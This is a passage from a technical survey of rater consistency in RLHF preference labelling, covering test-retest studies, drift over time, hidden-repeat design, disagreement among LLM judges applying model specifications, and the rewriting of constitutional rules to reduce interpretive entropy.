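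Reported agreement is harder to interpret when a project discards disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.701 and says that 15% of samples were removed because its raters, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus. Such filtering can raise agreement considerably if it is done before agreement is calculated. Suppose two raters agree on 75 of 100 pairs and use both labels equally often. Alpha is then about 0.5. If the developer removes 15 of the 25 disputed pairs, agreement rises to 88% and alpha to about 0.76, even though neither rater has changed a label. Anyone comparing successive batches needs the agreement figures from before filtering and the share of items removed from each batch.

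### Whether consistency matters for the trained model

Discarding inconsistent labels has not reliably produced better models. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve their reward model, and that low-confidence labels were still worth including.

At Apple, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), using a simulated walking figure instead of a language model. Fifty people watched each pair of clips and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. The researchers used the majority choice as the label, then trained controllers on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. The table gives each controller's performance as a fraction of the performance of a controller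 trained with the task's true reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement was worse than choosing at random for two tasks and made little difference for the third. One likely reason is that people agree most when one clip is obviously better, and a controller trained only on obvious cases learns little about finer differences. In the full training runs, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round of labelling to 0.45 in the last, yet after the last round the controllers trained on human labels fell behind those trained on labels computed from the true reward.

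This is good evidence against keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees, but weak evidence about rotating panels, because Metcalf and colleagues varied which pairs to keep but not the raters' standard. Each label was also the majority vote of 50 people, which had already removed most of the individual noise.

Random noise and a systematic shift have very different effects on training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who handles a share $\eta$ of items properly and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful raters prefer response A with probability $p$, the recorded probability is

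$$P(A) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Suppose 65% of careful raters prefer the direct lisinopril answer, and a fifth of all labels are random choices between the two answers. The direct answer then wins 62% of the time. The reward model still learns to prefer it, but slightly less strongly, and about 56% more labels would restore the lost precision. Noise on this scale is realistic. Liu and colleagues cite rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical rater, not just a careless few, labels similar prompts inconsistently. Some of that inconsistency may be justified, since similar prompts can differ in ways that matter.

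Collecting more labels does not correct a shift in the raters' standard. Suppose panel 1 prefers a direct answer to a cautious one 65% of the time, and panel 2 only 40%. The pooled preference for the direct answer falls as panel 2 adds labels. Once panel 2 has supplied more than one and a half times as many labels as panel 1, the reward model learns to favour the cautious answer. Llama 2's labelling project grew so quickly that its last five batches held 65% of all the labels. A shift of this size after the ninth week would therefore have been enough to reverse the result.

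The coin-toss model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in raters' state during a shift bias their labels in a consistent direction, and that this bias carries over into the trained model. For example, if tired raters tend to choose whichever response is quicker to read, the whole panel would favour short answers late in a long shift. Adding more tired raters would make that preference look more certain. A developer can test for this by sending the same pairs to raters at random points in their shifts and checking whether the preferred response depends on how long they have been working.

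## Studies that ask the same person twice

Suppose 60% of the labels on the lisinopril pair favour the direct answer. The panel may be divided, with six raters in ten always choosing the direct answer and the rest always choosing the cautious one. Or every rater may be undecided and choose the direct answer 60% of the time. Two different raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, so inter-rater agreement can't distinguish them. Test-retest consistency can, because the divided raters all repeat their first answer when they label the pair again, while the undecided ones repeat it only 52% of the time.

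More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ chooses the direct answer, and $\bar p$ the average over all raters. For a single pair,

$$\text{inter-rater agreement} = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2$$

$$\text{test-retest consistency} = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The gap between the two figures therefore measures how much the raters' settled leanings differ. The formula assumes that a rater's leaning stays the same between the two occasions and that the first answer doesn't influence the second, so drift and memory both distort the result.

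### How often people repeat their answers

Few researchers who work with labelled text ask the same rater to label an item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported test-retest consistency. Many of the other papers had no need to measure it, but 56 is still very few, and more than half of those were about machine translation. Where papers made the interval between labels clear, raters had mostly repeated the items within one session, when they might still remember their first answers.

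Abercrombie and colleagues argue that comparing the two figures can suggest why raters disagree. If each rater repeats their own earlier answers but disagrees with the others, the raters probably hold different views. If both figures are low, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may have been careless. They expected few cases in which raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers, apart from systematic errors and events that change a whole population's values. This pattern matters more in a long labelling project, because it would also appear if a whole panel drifted together.

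They tested the idea on 50 items from each of four datasets, all chosen because the original raters had often disagreed. Thirty people began the task, and 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

| Task | Different raters agree | Same rater repeats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is the sentiment positive or negative? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
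| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Different raters disagreed on 33.3% of items, and individuals contradicted themselves on 25.8%. By the formula above, which extends to three labels, stable differences between people account for 7.5 of the 33.3 points, or less than a quarter. The gap was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which looks like a question of logic. The researchers had expected the offence and sentiment tasks to be more subjective, but the data did not support this. However, 16 raters are too few to rank the tasks with confidence.

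To check the proposed explanations, two postdoctoral researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they rarely agreed with each other, and their categories did not explain the agreement figures. Repeating an item can therefore show that a rater's answer was unstable, but finding out why takes other evidence, such as the rater's own explanation.

### Disagreement worth keeping

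Many researchers object to aiming for a single standard. They argue that when several answers are reasonable, training raters to agree or taking a majority vote erases legitimate views, often those of minorities.

How far the objection applies depends on what the developer asks raters to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one role, called extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgement for them, and gives the InstructGPT and summarisation projects as examples. In that role, a rater who personally prefers the cautious answer should still follow the guideline, just as an exam marker follows the rubric. Other projects ask raters what they themselves want. Those raters should be free to disagree, but the question and the mix of people answering it have to stay constant. The objection is strongest against a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the researchers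 and then presents the remaining labels as what people prefer.

Repeats help to identify the disagreement that a labelling project should preserve. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two raters mark 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. The raters gave the same label 73.6% of the time, and on hidden repeats they matched their own earlier labels 76% and 84% of the time. The gap between these figures looks small because most uses annoyed neither rater. One rater marked 91 uses as annoying and the other marked 66, but they had only 19 in common. Each rater was far more consistent about which uses were annoying than this overlap would suggest, so the two had different tastes that a majority vote would hide.

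*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) extends the objection to individuals. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later than before. Shvets argues that these changes show where more than one reading is legitimate, and that combining raters destroys this information.

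Because there was only one reader, it is hard to know how general the pattern is. The functions also had names but no definitions, so the reader's interpretation of them could easily have changed between readings. Even so, a rater who wavers between the direct and cautious answers may have understood the choice well. The developer can preserve this ambivalence in the data by recording a tie or a weak preference, or by keeping both answers.

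### Preference labels after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on preference labels. It studied whether people like chatbot responses that use stored information about them. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

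| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| One response much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These raters failed to confirm nearly a third of their preferences when asked again, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and nobody else was better placed to say which response suited them. Some of the 24 unconfirmed preferences may have become ties, a milder change than a reversal, because the scale included "about the same".

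A consistency of 68% can mean that 20% of the first labels were wrong, rather than 32%. If each answer independently matches the rater's real preference with probability $q$ and otherwise reverses it, the two answers agree when both match or both miss. Then $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68$, which gives $q = 0.8$. Reward models can learn from labels that are right 80% of the time.

The sample is small, so the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for some participants being more consistent than others. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but with so few pairs it could be chance. The researchers nevertheless used only strong preferences to test their reward model, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls.

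### Similar prompts in place of repeats

Most preference datasets contain no deliberate repeats, so some researchers look for raters who happened to judge similar items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with PRISM and PluriHarms in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. To find similar items, they used software to convert each prompt to a list of numbers and measure how close the lists were. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair of similar items if the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

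These rates include both cases where the rater was inconsistent and cases where the items differed. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater gave different scores to different responses, as a careful rater might. In 44 of the 65, the responses also came from the same model, making them exact repeats. Among these, one rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers had selected pairs whose scores differed by 15 points, so, as they acknowledge, the 44 cases don't show how often raters change their minds about identical items.

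In PluriHarms, people score how harmful a prompt is, and the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that four of these pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt might ask for more graphic detail than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of observations differed by more than 15 points, compared with the headline figure of 36%. The 29% figure still depends on the researchers' judgement of which pairs are equivalent.

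In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin documents, in which the same phrases recurred weeks or months apart. The expert made the same decisions at least 99% of the time on identical and nearly identical phrases. Agreement on how the words were connected fell sharply when the phrases were only 50% similar. Phrases that different are not the same item, so they can't substitute for repeats in measuring consistency.

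Similar prompts are therefore a fair substitute for exact repeats only when the items are almost identical, including the responses. Otherwise, they test whether wording affects a rater's judgement. A developer who wants to use them could also have the same raters judge some exact repeats. If raters match their earlier labels on 75% of exact repeats and 60% of similar pairs, the 15-point gap comes from differences between the paired items.

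The distinction matters when a developer uses consistency scores to choose raters. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores, since someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to differ by 15 points. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with that rate. Whatever the cause, dismissing inconsistent raters could make a panel stricter even if the guideline stays the same.

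### Changes over weeks

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists at Duke University rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written control idea, then do so again a median of 23 days later. The control idea stayed the same so that any change in its ratings could be measured, and participants did not know it would return.

The scientists' scores for the control idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. This is weak evidence of drift in one direction, despite the paper's title, but there is much stronger evidence that individual scores are unstable. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if every scientist gave the same score twice, was 0.59. The typical error in a single score was 1.585 points, so one scientist's score had to change by more than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}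 \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$ points before the change clearly exceeded the noise.

Between the two rounds, the researchers adjusted an LLM evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas appeared better, but the gain disappeared after the researchers corrected for the change in the control. That correction is weakly supported because it relies on one control idea per person, and the interval around 0.44 is wide. The general warning is still sound, since a more generous panel makes a newer model look better.

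The importance that scientists gave to criteria such as originality and feasibility remained stable. If this also holds for preference raters, their choices between two responses should be steadier than their scores, since a general change in generosity affects both responses alike.

### Changes within a session

Raters can also change within a single session. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100. Accuracy was 94.9% overall but fell by more than ten points for 18 workers. If every worker had average ability, chance would have produced only about one drop that large. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops.

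Half of the 18 had passed the attention checks. One got nine of the ten checks right, but their accuracy fell to about 15% for a stretch mid-session before recovering. Ten checks in a session can easily miss a lapse like that. Fewer than one worker in a hundred had a large decline, but sorting images is much easier than comparing two medical answers. Preference labels usually have no correct answer to score against, so a developer would have to look for lapses by repeating comparisons.

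Practice, like tiredness, can change how raters judge. In the study of "rather than", one rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. That rater found 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set, while the other rater's figure fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The later set contained different uses, but the first rater's increase is consistent with criteria drift, in which seeing more outputs leads raters to revise their criteria.

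### An untested audit for distress

Some raters read about abuse, self-harm and violence for hours. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged strain makes raters favour responses that validate a distressed user's feelings first and give practical advice later. If a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer such responses, the panel's overall preference for them rises by three percentage points.

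Those numbers are illustrative. The paper has no direct evidence that preference raters change in this way, and the evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation. Its planned pilot would measure the emotional style of responses from three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, mainly to test whether the measures are reliable. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for that model's preference training, so a positive result could not show what distress does to human raters.

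Testing the hypothesis requires records of individual raters or a controlled experiment. A developer could randomise the order of work for raters who already handle disturbing material, and place hidden repeats before and after the disturbing batches. If strain changes preferences in the proposed way, raters should prefer validating responses more often after those batches, mainly on prompts about distress.

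### Designing hidden repeats

Zamaraeva and colleagues used a simple design that suits preference labelling. For each rater and batch, they took 40 items from early in the sequence, gave them new identifiers and mixed them into later work. They excluded these repeats from their main results. A developer should also choose the items at random, because repeating only disputed items, as Abercrombie and colleagues did, makes raters look less consistent than they are on ordinary work.

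Memory makes raters look steadier than they are. If a rater remembers a share $m$ of the repeated items and copies the earlier answer, and would otherwise repeat it with probability $s$, the measured consistency is

$$m + (1-m)s$$

With $s$ at 68% and a quarter of the items remembered, this comes to 76%. With a longer gap, raters remember fewer items, but their judgement has more time to change. In two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, consistency fell as the interval grew, over minutes to days in one and over a week to a month in the other. Fading memory and changing judgement would each produce that result.

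A sensible compromise is to repeat some items later the same day and others after two or three weeks. Same-day repeats mainly measure momentary wavering. Any further drop in agreement after the longer gap is an upper limit on how much a rater has changed, because remembering earlier answers inflates same-day agreement. Raters also drop out during long gaps. Nearly half of Abercrombie and colleagues' raters did not complete the study, and those who stay may be more consistent than those who leave. New raters have no earlier answers to repeat, so comparing them with departed raters still requires an anchor set.

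The order of the two responses should change on some repeats. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point, although one point is a large margin on a five-point scale. Order matters more for preferences than for similarity ratings. A rater who always picks the response on the left will seem consistent unless the order changes. Reversing a random half of the repeats reveals this habit and may also make the reversed pairs harder to recognise. The same study included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. In preference labelling, the right answer to such a pair is a tie.

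Forty repeats are too few to judge one rater's consistency. A rater whose true consistency is 75% could easily score between 62% and 88%. A panel is easier to assess because its raters' repeats can be pooled. Reliably detecting a fall in a panel's consistency from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 repeats in each period, or about 13 from each of 100 raters.

The direction of the changes can reveal drift with far fewer repeats. Raters who waver without drifting should switch from direct to cautious about as often as from cautious to direct, even when most of them favour one answer. If 400 repeats produce 100 switches, a split as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This test works only if the developer selects repeats without regard to the first answer. Otherwise a stable panel can appear to have drifted, as with the balanced samples in trend scoring.

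## Experiments on how written guidelines are read and revised

Hidden repeats can show that a rater's labels have changed, but not why. One possible reason is that the rater now reads the guideline differently. Researchers have studied this by watching people write and revise their own criteria, and by giving the same written rules to several LLM judges.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and other named entities from 100 tweets. Participants wrote their own criteria or edited ones that an LLM suggested, and marked outputs as good or bad. The software then searched for checks that matched their marks.

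Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. In a labelling project, a rater might start by penalising every missing safety warning, then penalise only the dangerous omissions after seeing how many responses lack a warning.

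Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. Participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria still refined them later, and some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, without believing it was bad. A test-retest check would count that consistency as reliability, even though the grades no longer reflected the participant's judgement.

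Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because the criteria depended on which outputs they saw. If so, each new model could lead raters to revise their criteria again. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, which was too short to test whether the criteria would settle. They were also free to set their own standard, so raters with an assigned guideline may change their criteria less.

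Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. Ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five LLMs wrote criteria for a prompt, read three responses to it, and then revised or added to their lists. People often added criteria to deal with an error or omission. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a response recommended them. All three groups also added criteria that matched features already in the responses, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone.

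That convergence suggests that criteria drawn from one model's responses may reward that model's habits. It seems sensible to draft a guideline before seeing any responses and then revise it against responses from several models. The study doesn't prove that the responses caused all the changes, though, because no participants spent the extra time without seeing them. Some of the later criteria may have come from thinking about the task for longer.

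### When principles conflict or give no answer

Even a settled guideline leaves raters some latitude, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls alignment discretion. In the paper's example, a user who feels tired asks a chatbot for help, and raters have three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. Each is reasonable, but raters who rank them differently will prefer different responses.

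To measure discretion, they ask which of two responses each principle favours, if either. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if two of them favour different responses, as helpfulness and referral to experts do for the lisinopril pair. They are indifferent if none favours either response, and the rater then has to decide on some other basis.

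Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets of human preference labels, with GPT-4o deciding which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on about 15–20% of pairs. When they agreed, the human label contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was harmful, so they were not disobeying the 21 principles. Two raters in the summarisation project disagreed on 28% of comparisons, so a rate of 28.9% could be ordinary inconsistency. Any mistake by GPT-4o also counts against the raters. GPT-4o's own preferences opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it had also supplied the judgements that made up the consensus.

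The method is more useful for comparing panels. For any two principles, Buyl and colleagues calculate how often a rater favours one over the other when the two conflict. If panel 2 favours helpfulness over referral less often than panel 1 did, the developer knows which priority has changed, provided both panels judged similar conflicts.

Rewriting the principles can't remove discretion altogether, because adding principles to cover more pairs can create new conflicts, and narrowing them to reduce conflicts leaves more pairs without an answer.

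### Three judges and one specification

LLM judges also read the same long document differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The judges classified 5,000 responses from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude classified 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these rates and the agreement between each pair of judges.

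| Judges | Agreement | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time, so Fleiss' kappa is only 0.42. Claude was the strictest, but severity explains only part of the disagreement. Removing enough of Claude's flags to match o3's rate would still leave the two disagreeing on at least 20% of responses. o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same number of responses but disagreed on 23%.

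One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Claude was more lenient on a request for a bank's loan-approval algorithm. It accepted a simplified educational example, while o3 judged that the example needed a disclaimer about financial advice.

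Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the specification rather than oversights. The cases they describe make this plausible, but some of the disagreement could be random variation within each judge, which only reruns could measure. They also designed the scenarios to force a trade-off between two values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

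The measured failure rate depends heavily on how a developer combines the judges' verdicts. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models behaved most differently from one another, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when a flag from any one judge counted as a failure.

These verdicts are on single responses, but a preference rater needs a guideline that helps them choose between two. In one scenario, every model refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the judges passed all of these responses. A rater comparing two of them would need a reason from outside the specification to prefer one.

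### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

The most detailed experiments on the wording of rules are those of He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They treat an ambiguous rule much as a lawyer would treat an ambiguous statute, and ask how far reasonable interpreters would disagree about it. If a share $p$ of interpreters say that a response complies with the rule, the entropy of their verdicts is

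$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. With five judges, there are three possible kinds of split:

| Split | Entropy | Pairs of judges that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 40% |

Suppose five judges apply a rule to ten responses and split 5–0 on six of them, 4–1 on three and 3–2 on one. The average entropy is (3 × 0.72 + 0.97) / 10 = 0.31. Two judges picked at random agree 82% of the time, but all five agree on only 60% of the responses.

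He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations.

Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test, so that result is less bad than it sounds. If each judge independently gives the usual verdict 87% of the time, at least one will dissent on half of the items, but any two will agree on 77% of them. That is about as well as o3 and Gemini agreed on OpenAI's specification.

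The worst rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges failed to reach consensus on 94% of conversations, and average entropy was 0.81, close to the 0.83 expected if five judges tossed coins. This is probably because most conversations had nothing to do with equality. If a response explains a spreadsheet formula, one judge may consider the rule irrelevant and pass the response, while another may fail it for not mentioning equal rights.

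This problem may be smaller for preference labels. Anthropic's original rules were for choosing which of two responses was better on some quality, and He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single response. A rater comparing two answers about spreadsheets could call them tied on equality.

### Prescribing a way to read the rule

Courts use interpretive conventions to limit how far judges can disagree. He et al. turned 12 of these into instructions for LLM judges. The "narrow" instruction was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and the "broad" one was to apply the rule in the way that best served its purpose. Another, "negative implication", was to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded.

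They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules the judges had disagreed on most. The table shows the average entropy without any instruction and with the instruction that worked best for each rule.

| Rule, in brief | No instruction | Best instruction | Which instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Negative implication |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word a meaning |
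| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Negative implication |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Broad, or harmonise the parts |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Harmonise the parts |

Only three of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction raised entropy, each by 0.03 or less, so telling judges how to read a rule usually helped. No single instruction was best for every rule. For example, the broad reading was among the best for the rule on assumptions about the user but slightly increased disagreement on the rule about human control.

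Limiting the permitted readings can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it never should. If a response passes under ten of 12 readings and fails under two, entropy is 0.65. If a developer then allows only one reading from each group, entropy rises to 1.

An instruction can also change which verdict judges agree on. The narrow and broad readings both reversed many of the judges' original verdicts, so choosing between them partly sets the labelling standard. The developer should choose the reading that gives the intended verdicts, even if judges agree slightly more under another.

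### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules themselves. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all 12 reading instructions to simulate 12 interpreters. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules with the most disagreement. In the simpler version, this model received three difficult conversations and generated ten rewrites. The software kept the rewrite with the lowest average entropy on a development set and repeated the process until the gain fell below 0.01.

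In the other version, reinforcement learning trained the rewriting model. Four-fifths of its reward came from agreement among the interpreters and one-fifth from keeping the text close to the original. The researchers tested the results on 5,000 new conversations. These were the best rewrites that most human reviewers thought had kept the original meaning:

| Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
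|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought and expression | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats" to humanity | "prioritize actions that reduce" risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
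| "minimize long-term risks" for humanity | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produced large reductions, but the 12 interpreters were one model under different instructions, and they disagreed about different rules than the five separate models did. The torture and free-expression rules were among the five most contested in the simulation, yet the five models had all agreed on more than three-quarters of conversations for each. The equality rule, which divided the five models most, was among the five most stable in the simulation. A rewrite that settles the simulated disagreement may therefore do little to reduce disagreement on a real panel, so a developer should test it on the judges or raters who will use it.

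### Agreement on the wrong rule

Three of the five rewrites changed a duty to oppose torture into a prohibition on promoting it. An answer about spreadsheets does neither, so every interpreter can pass it under the revised rule. This may well be closer to what Anthropic wanted in an ordinary conversation. But it also weakens the rule in conversations about torture, because a neutral reply to someone who praises torture could fail the original rule and pass the new one.

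This kind of loss doesn't show up in entropy, which isn't corrected for chance and is equally low whether interpreters pass or fail nearly everything. Twelve interpreters who each flagged a random 0.5% of responses, without reading the rule, would have an average entropy of about 0.025, slightly below that of the revised torture rule. The developer has to test a rewrite on a set with plenty of violations to find out whether it helps people recognise them.

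Some rewrites that lowered entropy were plainly wrong. The simpler method changed the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that each response include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Seven people compared the rewrites with the originals, scoring 1 if the rewrite mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The song rule averaged −0.86. A majority were satisfied with only one of the simpler method's five rewrites, but with all five from a model trained on the whole set of rules.

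The reward for staying close to the original probably helped, but it counts changed characters, and inserting "not" can reverse a rule while changing very few. The human review was therefore the more important safeguard. He et al. recommend ending the process with such a review, and note that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

A human author can also write a rule whose wording works against its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm that required a disclaimer and generic safety advice, without detail about what the advice was for. LLM judges marked responses that explained how to perform CPR as non-compliant, even though those instructions could have prevented the harm. The judges had followed the wording, so better agreement between them would not have fixed the rule.

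For the lisinopril pair, a developer could get almost perfect agreement with the rule "prefer the response that mentions a pharmacist". Raters would choose a response that gives a dangerous dose and a pharmacist's phone number over a correct response that doesn't mention a pharmacist. Before adopting a clearer rule, the developer should test it on anchor items whose verdicts have already been settled for good reasons, and check correctness as well as agreement.

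### Managing a revision

None of these experiments followed a labelling project through a change of guidelines, so advice on managing such a change must rely on indirect evidence. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people reassess earlier outputs after changing their criteria, as teachers regrade work after changing a rubric, but they did not test whether this improves the grades.

Recording the guideline version with every label is the easiest step to justify, because it takes almost no effort and helps distinguish rater drift from deliberate guideline changes, such as OpenAI's reversal of priorities during the InstructGPT project. Rulings that supervisors give outside the document, for example in a chat room, need version numbers too.

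The next step is to relabel a random sample of old pairs under both versions. Raters can't forget a new rule once they have read it, so the developer should assign each rater to one version by lot and collect two labels per pair under each. Let $a$ be the agreement between raters using the same version and $b$ the agreement between raters using different versions. If the revision reverses the correct verdict on a share $f$ of pairs, then

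$$b = (1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a), \qquad f = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

If $a$ is 72% and $b$ is 68%, the revision has reversed about 9% of verdicts. A developer who relabelled the sample only under the new version would see 32% of labels change and might attribute every change to the revision, although 28% of labels would have changed even under the old version. The formula gives only a rough estimate because it assumes that all pairs are equally difficult and that raters are equally consistent under both versions. Reliably detecting a four-point difference takes about 2,000 pairs for each agreement rate, but about 300 are enough for an 11-point difference, which corresponds to reversing a quarter of the verdicts.

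Trend scoring in exams follows similar logic and so supports this comparison, though exam boards use it to detect drift under an unchanged rubric. With an LLM judge, the developer can run both versions of the guidelines on every old pair as an inexpensive preview. The experiments on reading instructions show that LLM judges respond to such changes, but not that human raters would respond in the same way.

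If labels made under the old and new guidelines agree as often as labels made under the same version, the edit was only a clarification and the developer can keep all the old labels. If the revision covers one topic, such as medical dosing, the developer only needs to relabel or drop the pairs on that topic and check a small random sample of the rest.

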